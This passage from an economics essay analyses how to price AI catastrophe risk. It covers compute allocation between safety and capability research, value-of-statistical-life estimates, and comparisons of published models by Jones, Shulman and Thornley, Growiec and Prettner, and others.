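Taking compute from capability research removes more hazard because it also delays the finish by about three days, which gives the laboratory more time to learn.

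The delay also holds up the chips that research will free, so the cheaper source depends on what share of the laboratory's compute customers can use after the takeoff. Customers are the cheaper source if that share is above 63.5 percent, and capability research is cheaper if it is below. (The threshold is close to the 63 percent probability at which knowledge does the most good, but this is a coincidence.) Gan's two cases, 95 percent and 45 percent, fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

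| Change in assumptions | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Extra services lose value faster (fourth root of quantity) | 239.9% |
| Extra services lose value more slowly (power of three quarters) | 42.9% |
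| Service budget is three times as large | 106.5% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

A break-even share above 100 percent means capability research is the better source of compute, however much compute customers can use. The overall level of risk does not affect the break-even share, because raising or lowering all risks by the same factor changes the benefit from both sources in proportion. So people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe could still agree on where the compute should come from.

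They would first need to agree on the other inputs, which the evidence does not settle. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, it is the cheaper source in either of Gan's cases. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that capability research should be the source. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

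At this budget, the source matters less than the timing. Allowing cuts to capability research improves the best front-loaded plan by less than one percentage point.

### The judgments behind the numbers

The risk figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the probability of losing control at 75 percent at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. To calculate how productive safety research is, Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start during which safety research continues.

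The pause has to lower cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511. If the pause itself carried no risk, this would require

e^(−12σ) = 0.511 / 1.386,

so σ would be 0.083 a month. Including the risk during the pause raises it to 0.086. The productivity of safety research in the calibration therefore follows from two guesses and an assumption about what one of them describes. If the pause lowered the probability to 30 percent, σ would be 0.117 and the front-loaded plan would reach 43 percent. If the pause lowered it only to 50 percent, σ would be 0.060 and the plan would reach 58 percent.

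Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. The estimated benefit of safety research can depend heavily on the value assumed. In the allocation model, raising the safety share to 14.5 percent lowers the risk by 17 percentage points at the assumed productivity. At a quarter of that productivity, with the underlying dangers unchanged, the risk at full speed is 97.9 percent and the same policy lowers it by only 1.2 points.

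The unit of knowledge is also partly circular. Gan defines one unit by its effect on hazard, so it follows almost directly that a unit is worth the hazard still ahead. If a project removes 1 percent of later hazard, its benefit is 1 percent of later hazard. The formula is useful because it separates the size of the danger from the proportion a project removes, but the analyst still has to estimate that proportion.

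Another assumption is that knowledge protects equally well against every later model, which may not hold for a method like the deception detector. Gan gives a modified formula in which knowledge loses value as capability rises:

shadow value = ∫ₜᵀ e^(−δ(F(v) − F(t))) × hazard(v) dv

If knowledge from the start of the takeoff loses half its protective effect by the end, and hazard follows its original full-speed path, the shadow value at the start falls from 1.386 to about 0.89. At month 15 it is about 0.85, so early knowledge is worth only slightly more than later knowledge. Early spending may still be cheaper for customers.

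Gan also assumes that danger ends when the takeoff does, because an advanced system still under human control could help keep its successors safe. If state risk instead continues at a quarter of its final rate and then declines as knowledge grows, the full-speed probability rises from 75 to 95.6 percent. The hazard still ahead at the start rises from 1.386 to 3.1, so knowledge is worth more than twice as much in units of hazard. It is worth less than half as much in units of probability, because 0.01 more knowledge lowers the probability by only 0.14 percentage points.

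### Several laboratories

With more than one laboratory, the value of knowledge depends on who uses it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical laboratories that each contribute a third of the total hazard. Applied to this case, the shadow-value formula implies that 0.01 more knowledge lowers the 75 percent probability by 0.12 points if one laboratory keeps it secret and by 0.35 points if all three use it. Publishing a result can therefore triple its social value.

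The laboratories may also respond to safer technology by moving faster. In this model, they compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. When Gan raises the productivity of safety research by a quarter, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their original speed. But they increase their capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

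The shadow price should include this response. If laboratories reacted in the same proportion to a one-off gain in knowledge, the 0.35 points would shrink to about 0.25. That figure is rough because Gan tested lasting improvements in productivity.

In this model, limits on speed reduce risk much more than safety spending does. Racing laboratories complete the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk, while a common rule on capability research would extend it to 69 months and lower the risk to about 6 percent. Requiring every racing laboratory to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent. Combining that requirement with a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent.

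Gan chose the strength of competition to make the racing laboratories take 18 months, so the model does not independently predict their speed. The common rule also maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, which leaves out customers and everyone else. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 to 21 points.

### Rival countries

Knowledge that stays in one country cannot make another country's systems safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival that starts six months behind. The rival races, while the leader chooses the best constant share of capability research and keeps safety research at 5 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then 57 percent, with 24 points from the leader's systems and 33 from the rival's. A safety method that the leader did not share could reduce only the leader's 24 points.

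Competition from the rival can reverse a policy's effect. If the leader requires its capability researchers to use an older AI model, the risk from its own systems falls from 75 to 68 percent. When the rival is racing, the same requirement raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent, because the leader slows down late in the takeoff and the rival can catch up when models are most dangerous.

Shared safety research can also help an agreement last. Suppose both countries pause capability research while their stocks of chips keep growing. A country that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that resumed two years later would need less than 6. Inspectors therefore have to detect violations ever faster, which costs more, until monitoring is no longer worth its cost to both sides. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9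 months.

If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes safer and therefore worth more to each of them, and the agreement can last 25.5 months. The single-laboratory formula omits this benefit. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration and applied a simulated 32 percent cut in risk to an assumed 10 percent chance of catastrophe under cooperation.

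## Valuing a lower probability of catastrophe

In Gan's model, the value of safety knowledge depends on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe. To compare that reduction with a project's cost, an analyst needs a price of risk, which is the money value of lowering the probability by one percentage point. Economists usually derive this price from what people pay to make their own lives slightly safer.

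### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $14.2 million the value of a statistical life. They calculate it by dividing what a person would pay for a small cut in risk by the size of the cut ($1,420 / 0.0001), so it doesn't measure what anyone would pay to rescue a particular person or accept in return for certain death.

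The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million when assessing transport projects, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). If a road barrier costs $20 million and will probably save two lives, the department counts a benefit of $28.4 million and the barrier passes. The department started from $9.1 million for 2012, based on published studies, and raises the figure each year with prices and real incomes. It assumes that the value grows in proportion to income, according to its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*.

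*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes two ways of estimating the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can observe the risks people accept for money. If workers in a dangerous job earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers and face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year, their choice implies a value of $10 million. American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies on surveys. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

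Federal agencies generally use one value for people of all ages, but in 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance to test its results with a doubled value for children. It withdrew the guidance (Federal Register, 2026), partly because the evidence came from only four survey studies and because the value assigned to a person would have halved on their 18th birthday. If about a fifth of the population is under 18, doubling the value for children would raise the price of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about a fifth.

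### From one life to $34 trillion

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies a rounded value of $10 million to AI. To avoid a 1 percent risk of death, a person would pay

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000,

which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). For 340 million residents, the price of risk is therefore

$100,000 × 340 million = $34 trillion per percentage point.

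With the current official value, it would be about $48 trillion. Both figures assume that the catastrophe kills everyone, and both include only American residents. If it killed five people in nine, the $34 trillion would fall to $19 trillion. Including the 8 billion people abroad, whose average income is one-sixth of Americans', would add $133 trillion if the value of a life scales with income, or $800 trillion if every life has the American value.

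In Gan's model, raising safety knowledge by 0.01 lowers a 1 percent risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. At $34 trillion per percentage point, that reduction is worth $340 billion. But the catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of human control, which might not kill everyone.

A common objection is that this calculation applies a rate for small risks to a much larger one. The $10 million value comes from choices people make when they face risks of around 1 in 10,000. A risk of 1 percent is a hundred times larger, and few households could pay $100,000 per person without giving up things they badly need. The more they pay, the more each remaining dollar matters, so the rate should fall. The same rate also implies that everyone would pay $10 million to avoid certain death, which hardly anyone could afford.

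The objection is much weaker for a single project. If a project lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, each resident's willingness to pay is $100, well within the range that wage studies cover. The $34 trillion figure is therefore more reliable as a rate for valuing small changes than as the total value of removing a whole percentage point. An analyst also cannot simply add it to similar totals for pandemics and nuclear war, because people would have to pay for all of them out of the same income.

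Extinction also differs from ordinary death because everyone dies together. When one person dies, their children and projects usually carry on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to a shared risk than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The value of a statistical life could therefore be too low for extinction, and wage data can't show by how much, because no job pays a premium for a higher risk of extinction.

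### Jones's comparison with Covid

Jones begins with a rough benchmark from the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease killed about 0.3 percent of the US population, and Americans responded by cutting back on economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts put the risk from advanced AI over the next decade at least as high as 0.3 percent. If spending rose in proportion to risk, a 1 percent risk would call for spending about 13 percent of a year's GDP.

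Jones warns against relying on this comparison because there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The 0.3 percent is also the death rate after people had taken precautions, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the lost output prevented. And someone who stayed at home during the pandemic gained much of the protection personally, whereas a person who pays for AI safety research receives a tiny part of its benefit.

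The comparison does suggest a way to model the problem. In Jones's model, people have income y and spend x of it on reducing risk. At the end of a period of T years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x). If it doesn't happen, they enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V. They choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u is the utility of consumption and β discounts the future. At the best x, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as a dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

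s / (1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (remaining risk) × (value of life).

"Effectiveness" is the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more spending, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. American consumption is about $56,000 per person, so $10 million is about 180 years of it. Jones suggests 0.01 as a plausible minimum for effectiveness, which with a 1 percent risk gives

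0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 percent of income.

### The range of answers

For more exact results, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that returns diminish:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People care only about their own lives. The best share of GDP to spend each year is then 15.8 percent, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the answer moves when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

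| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
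| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

(More effective spending lowers the share to 12.5 percent because less money is needed to do the job.)

Counting a future generation raises the best share to spend the most, and reducing the removable share of the risk lowers it the most, but these comparisons depend on how far Jones varied each number. The size of the risk, the removable share and the value of life are multiplied together in the model, so halving any of them has exactly the same effect. Their practical importance therefore depends on how much people disagree about each one. The official range for the value of a life spans a factor of about 2.4, while the published estimates of AI risk listed by Growiec and Prettner run from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent. Disagreement about the risk therefore changes the result far more than disagreement about the value of a life, and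 at a risk of 0.1 percent the best share to spend in Jones's model is zero.

Jones then drew 10 million combinations of assumptions at random, with risks between 0 and 2 percent. With no value placed on future generations, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in 65.1 percent of the combinations, and spending nothing was best in 33.1 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10 percent, spending at least 1 percent was justified in 86.5 percent of combinations. These percentages describe the combinations Jones chose to consider, and they would be probabilities only if every value within each range were equally likely, which nobody has evidence for.

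### Willingness to pay and what the money buys

Willingness to pay isn't evidence that safety spending works, so Jones includes effectiveness as a separate term, but has to guess its size. The guess matters even more than the published results suggest, because Jones seems to mix up two units of time in the March 2025 version of the model.

In the baseline, Jones values removing the entire 1 percent risk at 1.2 years of income. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and removes only a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about 0.4 years. The programme therefore costs nearly four times its benefit. The discrepancy arises because the formula for risk includes the effect of ten years of spending, while the condition for the best share includes the cost of only one year.

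If the condition includes the cost of all ten years of spending, the first dollar spent on safety buys only about 42 cents of benefit, and the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline is zero. By a rough calculation, repeating the random draws with this correction lowers the share of cases in which any spending is justified from 67 percent to about 15 percent. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year would still be right in the baseline if safety work were effective enough that spending a year's GDP removed about 87 percent of the removable risk instead of half.

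To pay for itself, safety spending would have to be more effective than Jones's baseline assumes, but that may be a modest requirement because the baseline is very pessimistic. Under that baseline, the first $290 billion, about 1 percent of a year's GDP, would lower the risk by 0.0035 percentage points. At $34 trillion a point, this is worth about $118 billion. If the same money lowered the risk by 0.01 points, the benefit would be $340 billion, more than the amount spent. The case for spending 1 percent of GDP therefore depends on evidence about what safety work achieves, which the value of a statistical life doesn't provide.

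### A case that leaves out the distant future

Shulman and Thornley ask whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies more spending on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk stays constant. This gives each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event within ten years.

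They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 points. The calculation has three steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives on average (330 million × 0.055 percent).
2. At the lowest official value, $7 million per life, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 percent reduces it to $646 billion.

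The package passes even with these cautious inputs. About 80 percent of the life-years it saves belong to Americans who are already alive, so it would pass without counting anyone born later. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weak point is again the estimate of the package's effectiveness. To support the figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Their claim is a judgement, and someone who thinks the true figure is 1 in 10,000 would reject the package at the cautious values.

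The total is also a poor guide to the value of AI safety alone, because only up to $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance, while most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley point out that the pandemic measures could pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks as bad as Covid, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. At their cautious values, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about $6.5 trillion, so $10 billion of AI safety work would have to lower it by about 0.0015 percentage points to justify its cost.

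### A planner who would give up far more

Growiec and Prettner estimate much larger sums. They imagine a benevolent planner facing AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people and has taken over the main decisions. If the AI's goals match human interests, consumption grows very fast for ever. If they don't, humanity dies out. They calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, for ever, to make the good outcome certain.

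With logarithmic utility, where equal percentage gains in consumption are equally valuable, and an immediate extinction risk p, the share is

1 − e^(−p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ)).

C₀ is consumption today as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. With 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and p at 10 percent, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption. With a 1 percent risk at the takeover and another 1 percent risk fifty years later, the planner would give up 25 percent. This share stays above 10 percent for every growth and discount rate that Growiec and Prettner try, and they conclude that the world spends far too little on safety.

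They describe these low risks as matching the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01 percent. But the calculation assumes that an AI takeover has already happened. In the scenario they use to illustrate LeCun's view, a takeover has a 0.5 percent chance of happening. Before knowing whether it would happen, someone with those beliefs would give up about 0.14 percent of consumption. For the United States, that is still about $27 billion a year.

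The result also depends on the minimum consumption assumed necessary for survival. The published figures imply that C₀ is about 47,000, which matches measuring consumption in dollars and setting that minimum at $1 a year. A minimum of $500 would lower the 25 percent figure to 19 percent, and the smallest figure in the low-risk case from 12 to 6 percent.

| | Jones | Shulman and Thornley | Growiec and Prettner |
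|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1% over ten years, half of it removable | 1.85% over ten years, from three sources | 1% at an AI takeover and 1% fifty years later |
| Whose lives count | People alive now | Americans, mostly alive now | Everyone, now and later, with discounting |
| What spending achieves | A year's GDP removes 0.25 points | $400 billion removes at least 0.1 points | It removes all the risk |
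| Yearly amount | 15.8% of GDP for ten years, as published | About 0.14% of GDP for ten years | At least 10% of consumption for ever |

The three amounts measure different things. Shulman and Thornley give the cost of one package they think is worth buying, and more spending might also pass their test. Jones estimates the best level of spending given an assumed effectiveness. Growiec and Prettner give the most a planner would pay for complete safety, which is an upper limit on spending even if complete safety could be bought. Their planner also has more to lose, because the future includes endless rapid growth. Shulman and Thornley also assume that their package removes about 20 times as much risk per dollar as the first dollars in Jones's baseline.

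### Capability in the same units

A lower price for one side of the ranking is no use without a price for the other. Capability research can bring faster growth and better medicine, and an analyst can value these gains by asking how much extinction risk people would accept to get them. If W₀ is welfare without advanced AI and W₁ is welfare with advanced AI that turns out safe, people should accept the gamble as long as the risk is below

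1 − W₀/W₁.

Jones took this approach in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. With logarithmic utility, people would accept a risk of about 33 percent. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, they would accept 2 percent or less. But if AI also halves the death rate from ordinary causes, these more cautious people would accept about 25 percent.

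A simplified version shows why. Suppose a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, and people discount each later year by 2 percent, half of it because they may have died by then. Growth is 2 percent without AI and 10 percent with it. With logarithmic utility, AI raises lifetime welfare from 350 to 550 years' worth of today's consumption, so people should accept a risk of up to 36 percent. For the cautious people, suppose doubling consumption cuts the value of one more dollar to an eighth. However rich they become, a year of life is worth at most 6.5 years of today's consumption, compared with 6 now. AI raises their lifetime welfare only from 317 to 323, so they should accept a risk of at most 1.9 percent.

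Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which increases discounted years of life by a third. Welfare rises to 431 and the acceptable risk to 27 percent, because people value more years of life even when they have all the goods they want.

These totals are for advanced AI as a whole, but most real decisions are about how fast to develop it. The last column of the next table shows how far the risk would have to fall to justify a one-year delay, based on the same simplified model and assuming that the remaining risk is small.

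| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 36% | 0.72 points |
| More cautious | 1.9% | 0.11 points |
| More cautious, and AI halves the death rate | 27% | 0.58 points |

A capability project that brings AI forward by a year and raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points would therefore be worthwhile for people with logarithmic utility. It would harm more cautious people unless AI also lengthened their lives. Such a medical benefit is speculative, but if it is real, an analyst who leaves it out will rank capability work too low.

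Growiec and Prettner's planner is even more cautious. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of about 45 percent under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28 percent under the somewhat stronger risk aversion that they consider realistic. Growiec and Prettner don't count lower individual mortality as a benefit. They do consider whether AI could protect humanity from other causes of extinction, but argue that natural risks are too small for this to matter much and that AI could also make nuclear or biological disasters more likely. Two analysts with the same view of AI could therefore disagree about capability research because one values longer lives for people alive today and the other values only the survival and consumption of humanity as a whole.

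### Cheaper ways to save lives

Even if people would pay $10 million to save a statistical life, a donor shouldn't pay that much when another programme can save one for far less. Suppose a charity can prevent a death from malaria for $5,000. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 83 million deaths worldwide. The charity could prevent that many deaths for about $420 billion if it could expand that far at the same cost per death.

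For this donor, the relevant price of risk is $420 billion a point. A $100 million safety project has to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.00024 points to save as many lives as the charity. At $34 trillion a point, it would need to lower the probability by only 0.000003 points to justify its cost. A project between these thresholds is better than spending the money on ordinary consumption but worse than giving it to the charity.

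The right price depends on what the money would otherwise fund. A foundation that would otherwise buy malaria nets should use the charity's price. A government that would otherwise cut taxes should use willingness to pay. A company's safety budget mostly displaces capability research and services to customers, so cutting it wouldn't send money to malaria programmes. Shadow prices for chips rest on the same reasoning. The comparison with the charity also weakens as spending grows, because the charity will run out of people it can protect for $5,000 each.

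Health services in rich countries offer a less extreme benchmark. Analysts there often compare treatments by cost per quality-adjusted life-year, a year of life weighted by the patient's health. Shulman and Thornley say that American researchers frequently cite a threshold of $50,000, which has not kept up with inflation or incomes since the 1990s. At $100,000 per life-year, they value their 0.1-point cut in risk at about $412 billion, just above the cost of the package.

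### People who are not yet born

The $34 trillion covers people alive today. Including future people can change it slightly or completely, depending on how the analyst discounts their lives. Suppose that, without a catastrophe, 3.6 million Americans would be born every year forever, and that each life is worth $10 million in the year of birth. A 1 percent risk of extinction then costs $360 billion for each year of future births. At a discount rate of r, the present value of these losses is $360 billion / r.

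| Yearly discount rate | Added to the $34 trillion |
|---|---|
| 3% | $12 trillion |
| 1% | $36 trillion |
| 0.1% | $360 trillion |

At 3 percent, future people add about a third to the price. At 0.1 percent, they account for more than nine-tenths of it, and the interests of people alive today hardly affect the ranking.

As a middle course, Jones adds a single future generation as large as the present one and values each of its members at twice a middle-aged American, because they have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples the value at stake, but optimal spending in the published model rises only from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, because returns to spending diminish and each dollar of forgone consumption reduces welfare more than the last.

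Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, often argue that the loss of future generations would be the worst part of extinction. Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't base policy on this argument, because it would justify sacrifices by people alive today that voters wouldn't accept, very large ones for tiny cuts in risk. They also think policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the safety longtermists want, since the cheapest ways to prevent extinction also save many lives in the near term.

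Diminishing returns strengthen this point. Safer laboratories and early outbreak detection overlap, as do testing and monitoring AI models for deception, so each further measure on a longtermist's list would remove less risk. The argument is weaker if the affordable measures are poor at preventing extinction. Refuges may be such a case, since they would save few people now living but could help survivors rebuild.

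For refuges, Shulman and Thornley suggest counting what people would pay for the sake of others, including people not yet born. If Americans would pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. This method gives future people some weight without letting them dominate the calculation, but that weight depends on what present voters happen to think about. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences.

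## Benefits too large, too uncertain or too lumpy for a marginal price

The $34 trillion price of one percentage point of risk applies to small changes in risk. It becomes unreliable when a project is large enough to change the price itself, when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome would be, or when spending achieves nothing until it passes a threshold. These problems affect different projects, and some safety work avoids all of them.

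### Two projects that pass alone and fail together

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on which others society prevents. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society acts. Each would halve consumption at that date, so together they would cut it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption now and at the future date. The example has no discounting and sets η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, to 2, so welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption at the two dates.

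| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing either catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption, and people would give up 40 percent to prevent one while the other remains, so each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. But once society has prevented one, people would give up only 33 percent of what they have left to prevent the other, which would cost 35 percent of it. The best choice is therefore to prevent exactly one.

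In the example, the other catastrophe also raises people's willingness to pay from 33 to 40 percent, because it would leave them poorer and so make whatever they can save more valuable to them. This result requires η to be above one and assumes that people survive. With extinction risks, one danger instead reduces the benefit of preventing another. If a pandemic has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing extinction from AI saves, on average, only 80 percent as many lives as it would without the pandemic risk.

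For catastrophes that arrive at random, Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule. Let w be the share of consumption people would give up to prevent a catastrophe when all the others remain, and τ the share it costs. They convert both into units of welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s).

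Benefits add while costs multiply, so each project raises the benefit-cost ratio that the next one must exceed. If society is already preventing catastrophe 1, catastrophe 2 is worth preventing only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁.

Choosing projects one at a time can therefore miss the best combination. Suppose one project has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, and two smaller projects each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. The large project scores highest alone, at 1.33. All three together score 1.37, but the two small ones alone score 1.41. An analyst who started with the large project would never find that combination. With ten projects, there are 1,024 combinations to compare.

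Small projects can have the same problem if there are enough of them. If preventing each of many catastrophes is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent about 17 of them when η is 2 and only 6 when η is 4.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. On their rough figures, each is worth preventing when considered alone. If η is 2, society should prevent five of them, but not climate change or earthquakes. If η is 4, it should prevent four, including climate change. The list does not include AI, and adding it could change which of the others are worth preventing.

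The rule also covers partial reductions in risk. Suppose η is 2 and people would give up 40 percent of consumption to remove a danger completely. They would then give up about 0.66 percent to remove a hundredth of it. Multiplying that by 100 gives 66 percent, far more than the 40 percent they would give up to remove all of it.

Separate tests still give the right answer if η is exactly 1, or if the projects are few and small compared with the economy. They also work if both the costs and the benefits change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, though Martin and Pindyck consider this a less reasonable way to model costs. Capability investments face the same limits, because the rule also applies to research that raises the chance of something very good.

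### Projects that change the prices used to judge them

In the earlier example with 100,000 chips, one more chip was worth $5,000 a year. At that price, a national programme that took 75,000 chips would cost $375 million. But the total benefit from other uses would fall from $1,000 million to $500 million, so the true cost is $500 million. It is higher because the price of a chip rises as the programme takes chips from increasingly valuable uses.

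The discount rate can change too. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, study projects large enough to alter the growth of the whole economy. The discount rate for consumption is approximately

δ + η × g,

where δ is the rate at which society discounts future welfare and g is the growth rate of consumption. Suppose δ is 1 percent and η is 1. If a huge capability programme raised growth from 2 to 10 percent, the discount rate would rise from 3 to 11 percent. A $100 billion gain in 20 years would then be worth $12 billion today, compared with $55 billion at the old rate. The change matters less for a safety benefit that consists of saved lives, because the money value of a life also rises with income.

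Even with the right discount rate for the economy before the gain, an analyst can overvalue a large gain because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. With η at 1, valuing a one-off gain of 10 percent of consumption at the marginal rate overstates the increase in welfare by about 5 percent. The error grows roughly in proportion to the size of the gain.

To see whether such errors matter in practice, Dietz and Hepburn valued a plan to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million, using William Nordhaus's DICE model of the economy and climate. With δ at 1 percent and η at 0.5, the value from ordinary discounting differed from the true value by $25 trillion, or roughly 30 percent. With η at 1, the plan was slightly beneficial, but ordinary discounting showed a loss under two of the three growth forecasts they tried.

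They also examined a dam in Laos that cost about 10 percent of national consumption to build. Ordinary discounting noticeably misestimated the dam's net benefit for common values of η, but it got the sign wrong only when η was between 3 and 3.75. So even when a project is too large for marginal valuation to be accurate, deciding whether to build it can still be easy.

### Losses without a known limit

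Martin and Pindyck have to assume that extreme losses are sufficiently rare, because otherwise expected welfare in their model would have no finite value. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks what happens when nobody can be sure of this. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much consumption people would give up today for one more unit that they are certain to have in the future. That unit is worth most if a disaster has destroyed nearly everything else. Under four premises, the amount has no upper limit:

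1. Future consumption is uncertain, and nobody knows how widely its possible values are spread.
2. People learn about the spread from a finite number of observations, and their prior beliefs don't firmly rule out a very wide one.
3. However poor people are, a 1 percent fall in consumption raises the value of one more dollar by at least some fixed percentage.
4. There is no known floor under consumption.

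The result depends on whether the probability of worse outcomes falls faster than the value of an extra dollar rises. In the table below, η is 2, so each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. If the analyst knows the spread, the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. If the analyst has to estimate the spread, extreme losses follow a power law, here with an exponent of 10.

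| Fall in consumption, as a share of today's | Value of one more dollar | Likelihood if the spread is known | Likelihood if the spread is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1/10 to 1/100 | × 100 | ÷ 2,800 | ÷ 1,000 |
| From 1/100 to 1/1,000 | × 100 | ÷ 570,000 | ÷ 58 |
| From 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 | × 100 | ÷ 115 million | ÷ 18 |

When the spread is known, the likelihood falls much faster than the value rises, so the analyst can safely ignore the most extreme cases. When the spread has to be estimated, the value rises faster than the likelihood falls from the second row onwards, and each further step adds more to the total than the last. More observations raise the exponent and delay this point, but no finite number of them removes it.

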